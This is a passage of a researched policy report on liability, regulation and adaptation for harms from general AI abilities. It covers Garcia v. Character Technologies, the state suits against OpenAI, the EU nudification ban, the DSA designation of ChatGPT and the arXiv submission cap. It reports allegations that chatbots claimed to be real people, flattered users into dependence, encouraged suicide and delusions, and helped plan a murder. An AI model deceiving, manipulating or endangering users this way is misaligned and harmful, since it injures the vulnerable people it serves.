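Here x is also the amount the company spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, q is the probability that a suit follows, h is the harm, and y is what the company owns. The last term is the smaller of h and y because a company cannot pay more than it has. Society would prefer the company to minimise x + p(x) · h. Whenever q is below 1 or y is below h, the company spends too little on care.

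The table applies the same reasoning to the $10 million precaution. The figures are invented, and they ignore the developer's own legal fees.

| Situation | What the developer expects to pay | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of victims sue | $2 million | No |
| 25% of victims sue | $25 million | Yes |
| One class action covers everyone and has a 30% chance of winning | $30 million | Yes |
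| A state seeks $50 per victim and has a 40% chance of winning | $20 million | Yes |
| Every victim sues, but the developer has only $5 million | $5 million | No |

A class action is a single case on behalf of everyone in the same position. It makes small claims worth bringing because the lawyers take their fee from the total. If fees took $40 of each $100, the victims would get only $60, but the developer would still pay the full $100 and so have the same incentive to prevent harm.

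The claims in a class action have to be similar enough for a court to decide them together. This is easiest to show when a company has treated all its users alike. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside reviewers read millions of private conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Injuries from conversations with a chatbot vary much more. Two people who became delusional while using the same chatbot may have had different illnesses, family troubles and conversations, so a court would probably have to examine each case separately.

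State penalties avoid that difficulty, but they can push a developer's total liability above the harm it caused. If the developer expected to pay $300 million in class action damages, individual suits and penalties for $100 million of harm, it would be willing to spend up to $300 million on prevention, or it might withdraw a useful service. A court could instead increase damages to account for victims who never sue. If 2% of victims sued, awards of 50 times the harm, or $5,000 each, would bring the total back to $100 million. But this requires knowing the number of victims, which nobody knows for slow harms.

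### When liability works better than regulation

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does. A regulator that cannot see each company's circumstances has to set one standard for every company, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. General-purpose models make this problem worse because the same model drafts party invitations and talks to people in crisis. Any single standard for how the model writes would be wrong for most of its uses, whereas a court can consider one use at a time.

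Negligence law can also cost less to run than regulation. Shavell points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that courts examine a company's conduct only when harm has occurred, while regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone gets hurt. Courts can therefore look at each case in more detail.

The other two considerations favour regulation. Liability does little to deter a company that has few assets to lose or that victims cannot identify. Shavell observes that people may not sue over health and environmental risks because the harm is hard to trace or spread too thinly. Much of the harm from general capabilities has the same features.

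In Shavell's model, combining regulation with liability is usually best. Regulation sets a minimum level of precaution, and the threat of lawsuits leads companies with riskier products to do more. The minimum can therefore be lower than it would be under regulation alone. But if suits are too rare or companies are too poor to pay damages, liability adds nothing, and safety depends entirely on regulation.

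The basic model assumes that companies know how much harm they might do. Shavell extends it to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't, so regulation can correct companies that underestimate it. Some harms from AI fit neither version. If a chatbot gradually weakens its users' independent judgement, neither the company nor the regulator may know how large the harm is, so neither the fear of lawsuits nor an official standard would lead to the right amount of care.

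### How many users show signs of distress

Cases involving suicide and delusion are the best test so far of liability for harm from a general capability. The capability involved is sympathetic conversation, which most users want. The injuries are severe, the victims are identifiable, and the conversations often survive as evidence.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The percentages below come from *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, a figure from Sam Altman that month, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

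| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people may belong in more than one row. The signs are also rare, so false alarms could inflate the estimates. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users as suicidal, a third of the people in that row would be there by mistake.

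These figures measure how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and some may have felt better after the conversation. With more than a million such users a week, some will die by suicide after talking to ChatGPT even if it prevents more deaths than it causes. A death that follows a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the conversation caused it. Stronger evidence would come from the content of the conversation, such as a chatbot encouraging the person to die by suicide, or from a comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

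OpenAI published the estimates along with changes to its default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. Liability should encourage precautions like these, which left the model as fluent as before. But OpenAI counted bad replies, so the reduction does not show how many people the changes helped.

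### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024.

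According to the complaint, Sewell became dependent on the app within a few months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. This suggests how hard causation can be to establish, even for a professional treating the person. The court did not have to decide what caused the death, because the defendants had asked it to dismiss the case. At that stage, a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim.

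In May 2025 the court allowed most of the case to continue. It found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because Florida law requires a company to take precautions when it creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control that risk. It also let her argue that the company had deceived users, since many of the characters allegedly insisted they were real people. It rejected a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself.

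Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, so product liability did not apply. The court treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas it expressed. The claimed defects included failing to check users' ages, offering no way to report problems, giving characters human mannerisms, and not letting users exclude indecent material.

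This distinction suits general capabilities fairly well. A developer cannot remove a chatbot's ability to hold a sympathetic conversation without ruining the product, but it can add an age check or stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. If courts focus on such features, the threat of liability will lead developers to spend money on precautions that place little burden on honest users.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical. He argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can discuss a defect in the app without discussing what the app does. This is a good objection to treating human mannerisms as a design defect, because a character's hesitations are part of the text it produces. It is less convincing for a missing report button, which a court can assess without reading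 any conversations.

Goldman also worries about liability for companies that supply models to others. The court let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI, partly because the underlying model allegedly originated at Google. Goldman expects that suppliers would stop letting other businesses build on their models if they were strictly liable for what those businesses built. Yet the supplier may be the only company able to correct a fault in the model. A narrower rule could make suppliers liable for faults that were present when they delivered the model, and the app's maker liable for what it added.

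The ruling may also discourage research. Garcia's complaint cited Google employees who had warned, before Character.AI existed, that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. The court thought such allegations, if true, could support the conclusion that Google knew the product was defective. Claimants could similarly use OpenAI's estimates of distress to show that the company could foresee harm. A company that fears this might study its users less, and the public would then know less too. Courts or legislatures could counter that incentive by treating a failure to investigate obvious risks as carelessness in itself.

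The parties settled before any court decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the case set off a wave of similar suits. In October 2026 Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts, and began looking for a buyer. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It had also struggled to earn money, so the lawsuits were at most part of the cause.

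### The cases against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company of selling a dangerous product that played a part in mass shootings and suicides (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Florida wants to hold OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable, and the penalties could run into billions of dollars. A personal claim could influence executives' decisions even though the company can easily afford to pay damages. Florida's attorney general has since asked for a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

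Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states coordinated their complaints and share lawyers but filed separately. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and weakening critical thinking.

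Few individuals could win a case over weaker critical thinking, because they could not prove how well they would have reasoned without ChatGPT. A state may be able to cite it as one example of how OpenAI's safety claims were misleading. But the state could win without establishing how much harm ChatGPT does, so a finding that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety would not establish that ChatGPT causes suicide.

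The states also cite some OpenAI models' flattery of users as evidence that the company wanted to make users dependent. A court could expect a developer to train flattery out of a model without making the model less capable.

Individuals have brought most of their cases in California, where many now belong to a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Unlike in a class action, each claimant keeps a separate case, but the court can deal with shared questions together, such as how OpenAI designed and released GPT-4o. This reduces the cost of suing while still allowing the court to assess each injury separately.

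Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the claimants, expects three of its October cases to join the proceeding. One concerns a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. In the other two, the claimants allege that months of manipulation by the chatbot made them psychotic, and both are recovering. These accounts come from the claimants' lawyers, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer them at trial.

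Other suits involve different uses of the same general ability. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* reports that the daughter died after stopping her medication and that no court has tested whether stopping it contributed to her death. In November, Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reported a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him. A test for dangerous capabilities would probably not have predicted either case, because one involves ordinary medical conversation and the other a false belief about a marriage.

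None of the chatbot cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. Similar claims are before courts in nine states, so OpenAI might win in one state and lose in another over the same product. A company that sells one chatbot nationwide would then have to decide whether to follow the strictest ruling everywhere.

### The main defences

**Free speech.** The defendants in Garcia argued that the US First Amendment protected their users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The court agreed that the company could raise its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". It wanted to know whether text from a language model expresses anyone's ideas, as a film or video game does. Goldman thinks strings of words are obviously speech and the only real question is who is speaking. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech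 organisation FIRE, adds that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades.

Goldman and FIRE may well persuade a higher court that the output is speech. Such a ruling would not end every claim, because the law already punishes some speech, including fraud. It would probably protect a chatbot that expresses a gloomy philosophy more than one that falsely says it is a licensed therapist. The parties settled Garcia, so that case will not resolve the question.

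**Platform immunity.** Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post, so someone defamed on a social network usually has to sue the author rather than the network. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to this protection because its own model composes the reply. The defence might be stronger for characters that users design themselves, but Garcia's complaint alleged that even those relied mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data. Stan writes that courts have rejected the immunity defence for chatbots, though the Garcia ruling was based on other arguments.

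Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide. In Florida, the usual exception covers those with custody of the person, such as a hospital. Garcia's lawyers could not cite any authority for extending it to an app, and they succeeded only because the court found a more general duty to control foreseeable risks.

The defence is stronger when the user hurts somebody else. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The first argument depends on what the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT contained. If a court rejected the second and recognised a duty to warn, companies would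 have a reason to report more users to the police, including many who were no threat.

A chatbot that writes a fraudster's emails offers the same service to everyone, including many people who use it lawfully. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for helping the terrorist group ISIS, in part because ISIS had used the platform just like anyone else. The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs. A fraud victim who sued a chatbot's developer could not usually argue that the developer had tailored its service to the fraudster. The victim would have a better case if the developer had ignored repeated warnings about the fraudster's account, because the complaint would then concern how the developer treated a known offender rather than its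 model's general ability to write.

### European product liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software, which avoids the American argument over whether software is a product. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, and the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. This could help someone whose illness worsened while they were using a chatbot but who cannot examine how the model works.

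The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the victim of an AI-written scam. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving those claims to each country's own rules of evidence.

### Harms that lawsuits miss

In a typical self-harm case, the claimants know which chatbot the person used and may have the whole conversation. A pensioner who gives money in response to a fake charity's email has only the email. ChatGPT might have written it, or a model on the fraudster's own computer, or the fraudster. The developer's logs might show where it came from, but the pensioner does not know which developer to ask. So q is close to zero for any one developer, and even a very large damages award would hardly change that developer's behaviour.

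A record-keeping requirement would not solve the problem, because nobody could enforce it on open-weight models that fraudsters run themselves. The pensioner would often do better to claim against the bank that transferred the money. The bank is easy to identify, has assets, and can delay a suspicious payment whether a person or a model wrote the email.

Lawsuits also need a claimant with a recognised injury, and harm from general capabilities can be easier to see in statistics than in any one person's life. The students who relied on an AI tutor did worse in examinations on average, but a particular student could hardly prove that the tutor lowered their grade. If a company receives thousands of equally polished complaints and overlooks the serious ones, the customers it overlooks may never find out why.

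Institutions that deal with the consequences sometimes try to sue on their own behalf. School districts, for instance, pay for counsellors when many pupils become unwell. But in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Schools that tried to recover the cost of harm from chatbots might meet the same obstacle. State attorneys general have done better, and Bernard and Hendrix call the states' August settlement with Meta a landmark. When harm is spread across many people, states may be the only claimants with both the legal power and a reason to sue.

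Even a strong claim is worth little if the defendant cannot pay, which Shavell and other economists call the judgment-proof problem. Character.AI was once worth more than $1 billion, but claimants who had not settled before its bankruptcy may have to compete with its other creditors. That makes the claims against Google more important, because Google can pay. A small company that builds a companion app on a free open-weight model may have no wealthy partner for claimants to sue, and it can take large risks with other people's safety even though it has few assets to lose.

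Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, since an insurer could pay the victims and charge careless companies more. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and for chatbots they have only several dozen unresolved lawsuits and some settlements. Early premiums might therefore be too low to encourage care, or so high that only the largest companies could afford them.

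## Laws on particular uses and changes in the institutions affected

A court can make a company pay for an injury, but only after somebody has suffered it, identified the company and sued. A legislature can act earlier by banning one harmful use of an AI ability, or attaching duties to that use, without changing the rules for other uses. Banks, schools, journals and other institutions can also change their procedures so that the harmful use does less damage.

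### Sexual images made without consent

Nudification tools turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. They rely on image editing, which most people use for holiday pictures and product photographs. In late December 2025 the social network X added picture editing to Grok, its built-in chatbot. Users made and shared an "avalanche" of sexualised fakes of women and girls, according to Seck and Maier's *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026). European regulators opened investigations into X under rules on platforms and personal data. X announced changes in January, but these did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

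There is no reliable count of the victims. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that the leading nudification websites drew over 38 million visits in October 2026, more than 6 million of them from the EU. A visitor may make no pictures or dozens, and the figure leaves out general chatbots and models that people run at home.

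The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. Websites that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. But the victim has to find the image first, and by then other people may have copied it. The removal rule also doesn't help when someone makes an image and only shows it to friends on a phone.

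European law had a similar gap. Platforms had to remove illegal content once they knew about it, but this duty did not cover websites that made the pictures and left the sharing to their customers. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw a "lacuna in the law" and a chance to fill it. They added a ban on nudification apps to the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

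The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains a ban that covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's explicit consent.

| | US Take It Down Act | EU ban, for images of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Person who makes the image | Commits a crime by publishing it or threatening to | May not use AI for this purpose, but private use may be exempt |
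| Dedicated nudification app | Has no duty as the maker of the image | May not operate without a reliable way to establish consent |
| General image model | Has no duty as the maker of the image | May operate with reasonable and adequate safeguards |
| Website that hosts the image | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Has duties under other EU law |

The EU ban on use applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that the ban also covers private individuals, but the definition makes this doubtful. A man who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photograph and keeps the result may therefore escape the ban, though national criminal law might still apply. Seck and Maier note that from 2027 an EU directive will make it a crime throughout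 the Union to produce such an image and then make it public.

### How the ban treats a general image model

The preamble to the European rule states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or edit images. A company breaks the rule only if it offers a system intended to make the forbidden material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards on a system that makes such material in a way that is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", without significant technical modification.

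Suppose a regulator tests an AI photo editor with 1,000 requests to undress a stranger, some worded to hide their purpose. If the editor produces a nude 400 times, the outcome is clearly foreseeable and reproducible. The company might then train the model to refuse, filter the finished pictures and suspend users who keep trying. If a second test produced two nudes in 1,000, the company would argue that its safeguards were adequate. The regulation calls for measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, but it sets no failure rate.

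In March, while lawmakers were still negotiating, Seck and Maier complained that the proposals gave too little detail on which measures would be enough. They wanted companies to explain their safeguards in a form that independent technologists could test. The final text improves on the proposals by listing possible measures, but it leaves regulators with the hard task of judging which are enough. The Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

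After release, companies must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. This is necessary because updates can introduce new ways to misuse a model. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) describes how an update to Grok's image-editing tools created a loophole, so a test of the earlier version would have missed it.

Many of the Grok pictures would still be legal under the ban. Seck and Maier pointed out that pictures of women in bikinis would often fall outside the proposals, and the final text excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. A wider ban would have protected more women, but it would also have covered swimwear advertising and made it harder for a filter to identify banned pictures. An app that makes nude pictures lawfully also has to collect evidence that the person agreed, and Seck and Maier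 worry about how such records could affect sex workers, among others.

Open-weight models are harder to fit into the rule. Alexandersson says the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned practices, so someone who adapts a free image model to undress people and offers it as a finished system may break the law. It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who only distributes the model's parameters. The original developer could argue that removing its safeguards counts as a significant modification, which would be a strong argument if the removal took weeks of expert work but a weak one if it only took deleting a line of code.

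### The first day of enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification website with annual sales of €2 million would therefore be fined at most €140,000. The fines are a much greater threat to a large company with a general image model, which already has a reputation to protect. Regulators can also order a system off the market, which is a more serious threat than the fine to a small website with nothing else to sell.

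On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU. The tenth, which seemed to be offline, was governed by Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The number of sites still online suggests that anonymous website owners outside Europe will not comply voluntarily, though one day is too short to judge a law.

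The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop these tools from spreading. Working through such companies is probably the more promising approach, because a nudification site needs customers to find it, and a few companies control the app stores, search results and advertisements that lead customers to it. Even perfect enforcement in Europe would affect only about a sixth of the visits to the sites in the October count.

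This kind of ban suits sexual imagery because the forbidden output is recognisable and few honest users want it. It would add little to existing fraud law. A legislature could require chatbots to have "adequate safeguards" against writing scam emails, but a regulator could not test those safeguards in the same way, because an appeal for a fake charity reads like one for a real charity.

### Labels and disclosure

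A law can instead require people to disclose when something is artificial. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required that chatbot users be told they are dealing with AI and that people who publish deepfakes label them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies must also mark whatever their systems generate, including text, in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Jarovsky.

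Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines interpreted these duties broadly. Content that realistically depicts a person would need a label even if the person did not exist and nobody meant to deceive. A chatbot would have to identify itself as AI at first contact rather than in the small print. Publishers can leave some AI-written text unlabelled if they take editorial responsibility for it, but a quick check by an employee would not be enough.

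Labels can help when harm comes from people mistaking who or what made something. A voter can discount a realistic video of a politician if the label is visible. But as Seck and Maier observe, labelling does little to prevent fake nudes and gives their victims no redress. Labels also depend on the honesty of whoever applies them, and a fraudster who writes to pensioners for a fake charity won't add one.

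The company that makes the system adds the machine-readable mark, so it is supposed to work without the user's cooperation. But rewriting a passage can often remove a mark in text, and a person who runs an open-weight model can usually turn the marking off. If most honest material carried a mark, readers might also come to trust unmarked material, including a fraudster's email.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the liar's dividend, which is the opposite of the danger that people will believe fakes. Once people think that anything could be fake, a public figure can dismiss a genuine recording. Labelling fakes does not solve this, but a camera that records where and when it took a picture might, because a journalist could then show that the picture was authentic.

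It is also uncertain how much disclosure reduces persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, so the results cannot show whether disclosure would have weakened the AI's advantage. People who know they are talking to an AI might be more sceptical, or they might trust it more because they assume it has no motive.

### Companion chatbots

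Companion chatbots offer friendship or romance. The EU's disclosure rule addresses one allegation against Character.AI, that its characters insisted they were real people. It does much less about dependence, because a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening usually knows it is a machine and learns nothing from a reminder at the start of each conversation.

A law on AI companionship could require an age check, a break after several hours, or a referral to a human when someone talks about suicide. Legislators would have to decide which products it covers. A law limited to apps sold as companions would not protect people who confide in a general chatbot, while a law covering every chatbot that can hold a sympathetic conversation would also apply to chatbots built into tax software.

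A law on AI companions could follow the EU's nudification rule in defining which products it covers. It could cover products intended for companionship, and also general chatbots whose design foreseeably makes many users dependent, unless they have adequate safeguards. Dependence would be harder for a regulator to identify than a nude image because it appears over months. The regulator would need to follow users over time or accept indirect signs, such as how often people talk to the chatbot late at night.

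### Duties that start at 45 million users

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, imposes its strictest duties on those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

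OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, users' mental and physical well-being, elections and fundamental rights, among other things. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that the company must repeat the assessment every year and before adding any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Independent auditors will check its compliance.

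It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat service, which does not always search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messages, so it might also exclude ordinary chat from ChatGPT's designation. But the law also requires companies to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat is one of them. This matters a great deal for emotional dependence, which is much more likely to come from conversation than from search results.

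A trigger based on the number of users suits diffuse harm better than one based on the computing power used in training, because a harm too rare to notice in a small service can affect thousands of people in a large one. Regulators can also apply it without a threat model or a capability test, and a provider that crosses the threshold has to look for harm but doesn't have to stop the service. But the number of users is only one factor in the total harm, as these invented examples show.

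| Service | Monthly users in the EU | Users harmed each month | People harmed | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 150 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 | Yes |
| Companion app | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | No |
| 50 small apps built on one model | 50 million in total | 1 in 50,000 | 1,000 | No |

The companion app does the most harm in this example but has no extra duties. The 50 small apps have none either, because users are counted separately for each service, even though one fault in the model they share could harm people through all of them. Nudification sites would also be far below the user threshold, judging by their 6 million monthly visits from the EU. Some harms grow with the number of messages rather than the number of users. A fraudster who sends 100,000 emails to pensioners counts as one user, because the recipients are not counted.

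The user threshold also triggers duties slowly. Slaughter and May report that ChatGPT passed 120 million EU users in late 2025, well over twice the threshold, while lawyers debated whether a chatbot could count as a search engine. The first duties will apply more than a year after that. A lower threshold with lighter duties, for products aimed at children or lonely people, would cover some smaller services sooner.

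The most useful consequence may be access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks and judge whether its countermeasures work. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. OpenAI can still ask to protect its trade secrets, so the usefulness of this right will depend on how much data the company has to release.

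### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between changing AI and adapting to it. Developers can change what a model can do or who can use it. Adaptation means reducing the harm from an ability while taking its existence and spread as given. They compare it to adapting to climate change, where a sea wall reduces flood damage without reducing emissions.

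They follow a harm from the use of a system, through the first injury, to the wider consequences. Society can intervene before each of these:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, for example by threatening punishment.
- Defence stops the use from succeeding.
- Remedy limits what follows once it has succeeded.

In one example, a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping employees' contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief does not know which to believe.

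The same scheme fits harms from other ordinary abilities.

| Harm | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake charity appeals | Banks check who is opening an account | Banks delay a first payment to an unfamiliar account | Banks refund victims |
| Mistranslation in hospitals | Hospitals keep AI translation out of emergencies | Interpreters check a sample of translations | Hospitals keep enough interpreters to take over |
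| Students who rely on an AI tutor | Schools choose tutors that give hints before answers | Teachers regularly test students without the tutor | Schools give extra lessons to those who have fallen behind |

None of these measures requires anyone to know which model caused the harm, so they work equally well whether it came from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a person. This is their main advantage over usage policies and monitoring. It will matter more as models get cheaper, because a government could hardly supervise everyone who can afford to train one once the price has fallen far enough. Bernardi and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that two years later.

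Adaptation can also be slow. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood, and the effects of AI are harder to trace than those of cigarettes. Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations, without claiming that any particular one works. Someone still has to test each measure and drop it if it fails. For instance, a bank could delay first payments for half its customers and see whether they lost less to fraud than the other half.

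### Two papers a month

Scientific publishing is already adapting to a rapid increase in text. arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before formal review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. If each took 15 minutes, handling them would take about 14 full-time workers a month.

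Boboris explains that the time it took to write a paper used to limit how many one person could submit, so moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond that limit. AI removed it. On 1 October arXiv capped submissions at two a month per submitter, which it called a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out better rules. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, the cap is avoidance because it makes it harder to flood the site with papers, and better moderation tools would be defence.

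Submissions still rose, and Times Higher Education reported in November that arXiv had received a record 42,152 in October. The cap limits submissions per person, so about 21,000 people who each sent two papers could have produced that record without breaking the rule. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by having different co-authors submit, because it applies only to the person who sends the paper.

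Part of October's increase came from its extra day. Submissions per day rose by only about 1%, compared with average growth in submissions of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed the growth, or October may have been an ordinary variation. The October figure therefore does not prove that the cap failed, and it will take several more months to tell whether the cap slowed growth.

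STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried a broader set of rules for 2027. Its programme committee believes AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, all submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. In November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences.

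The video is the more interesting idea because it tests whether an author understands the proof. A well-written proof used to be fair evidence of that, just as a careful letter of complaint was evidence that the customer had a serious grievance. An explanation on camera restores some of that evidence, though an author could read out a script that a model had written. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but the questioning would take far more of the reviewers' time.

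AI helps people find results as well as write them up, so some of the new papers at both institutions are surely good. A cap on each author's submissions applies regardless of quality, so it blocks a prolific researcher's third good paper of the month but allows two bad ones from somebody else.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's submission cap fits the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare, so researchers who use AI to get from one question to the next in days will have to wait. Cutts (2026) defends the cap in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. Avasthi is right that the cap reflects moderators' time rather than the amount of good work. But moderators had run short of time, and letting weak papers bury strong ones would not help fast researchers either. The objection will be much stronger if arXiv still has the same cap in two years.

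### Who pays and whom the limits hurt

Companies that sell writing tools earn money from each extra paper, while arXiv's volunteers do the extra work. The burden of adapting to AI often falls on people and institutions other than the companies that profit from it. Banks pay for fraud checks, schools for new examinations and hospitals for interpreters they rarely use. These institutions can seldom recover the money by suing for damages, because their losses are indirect and result from many people's lawful choices.

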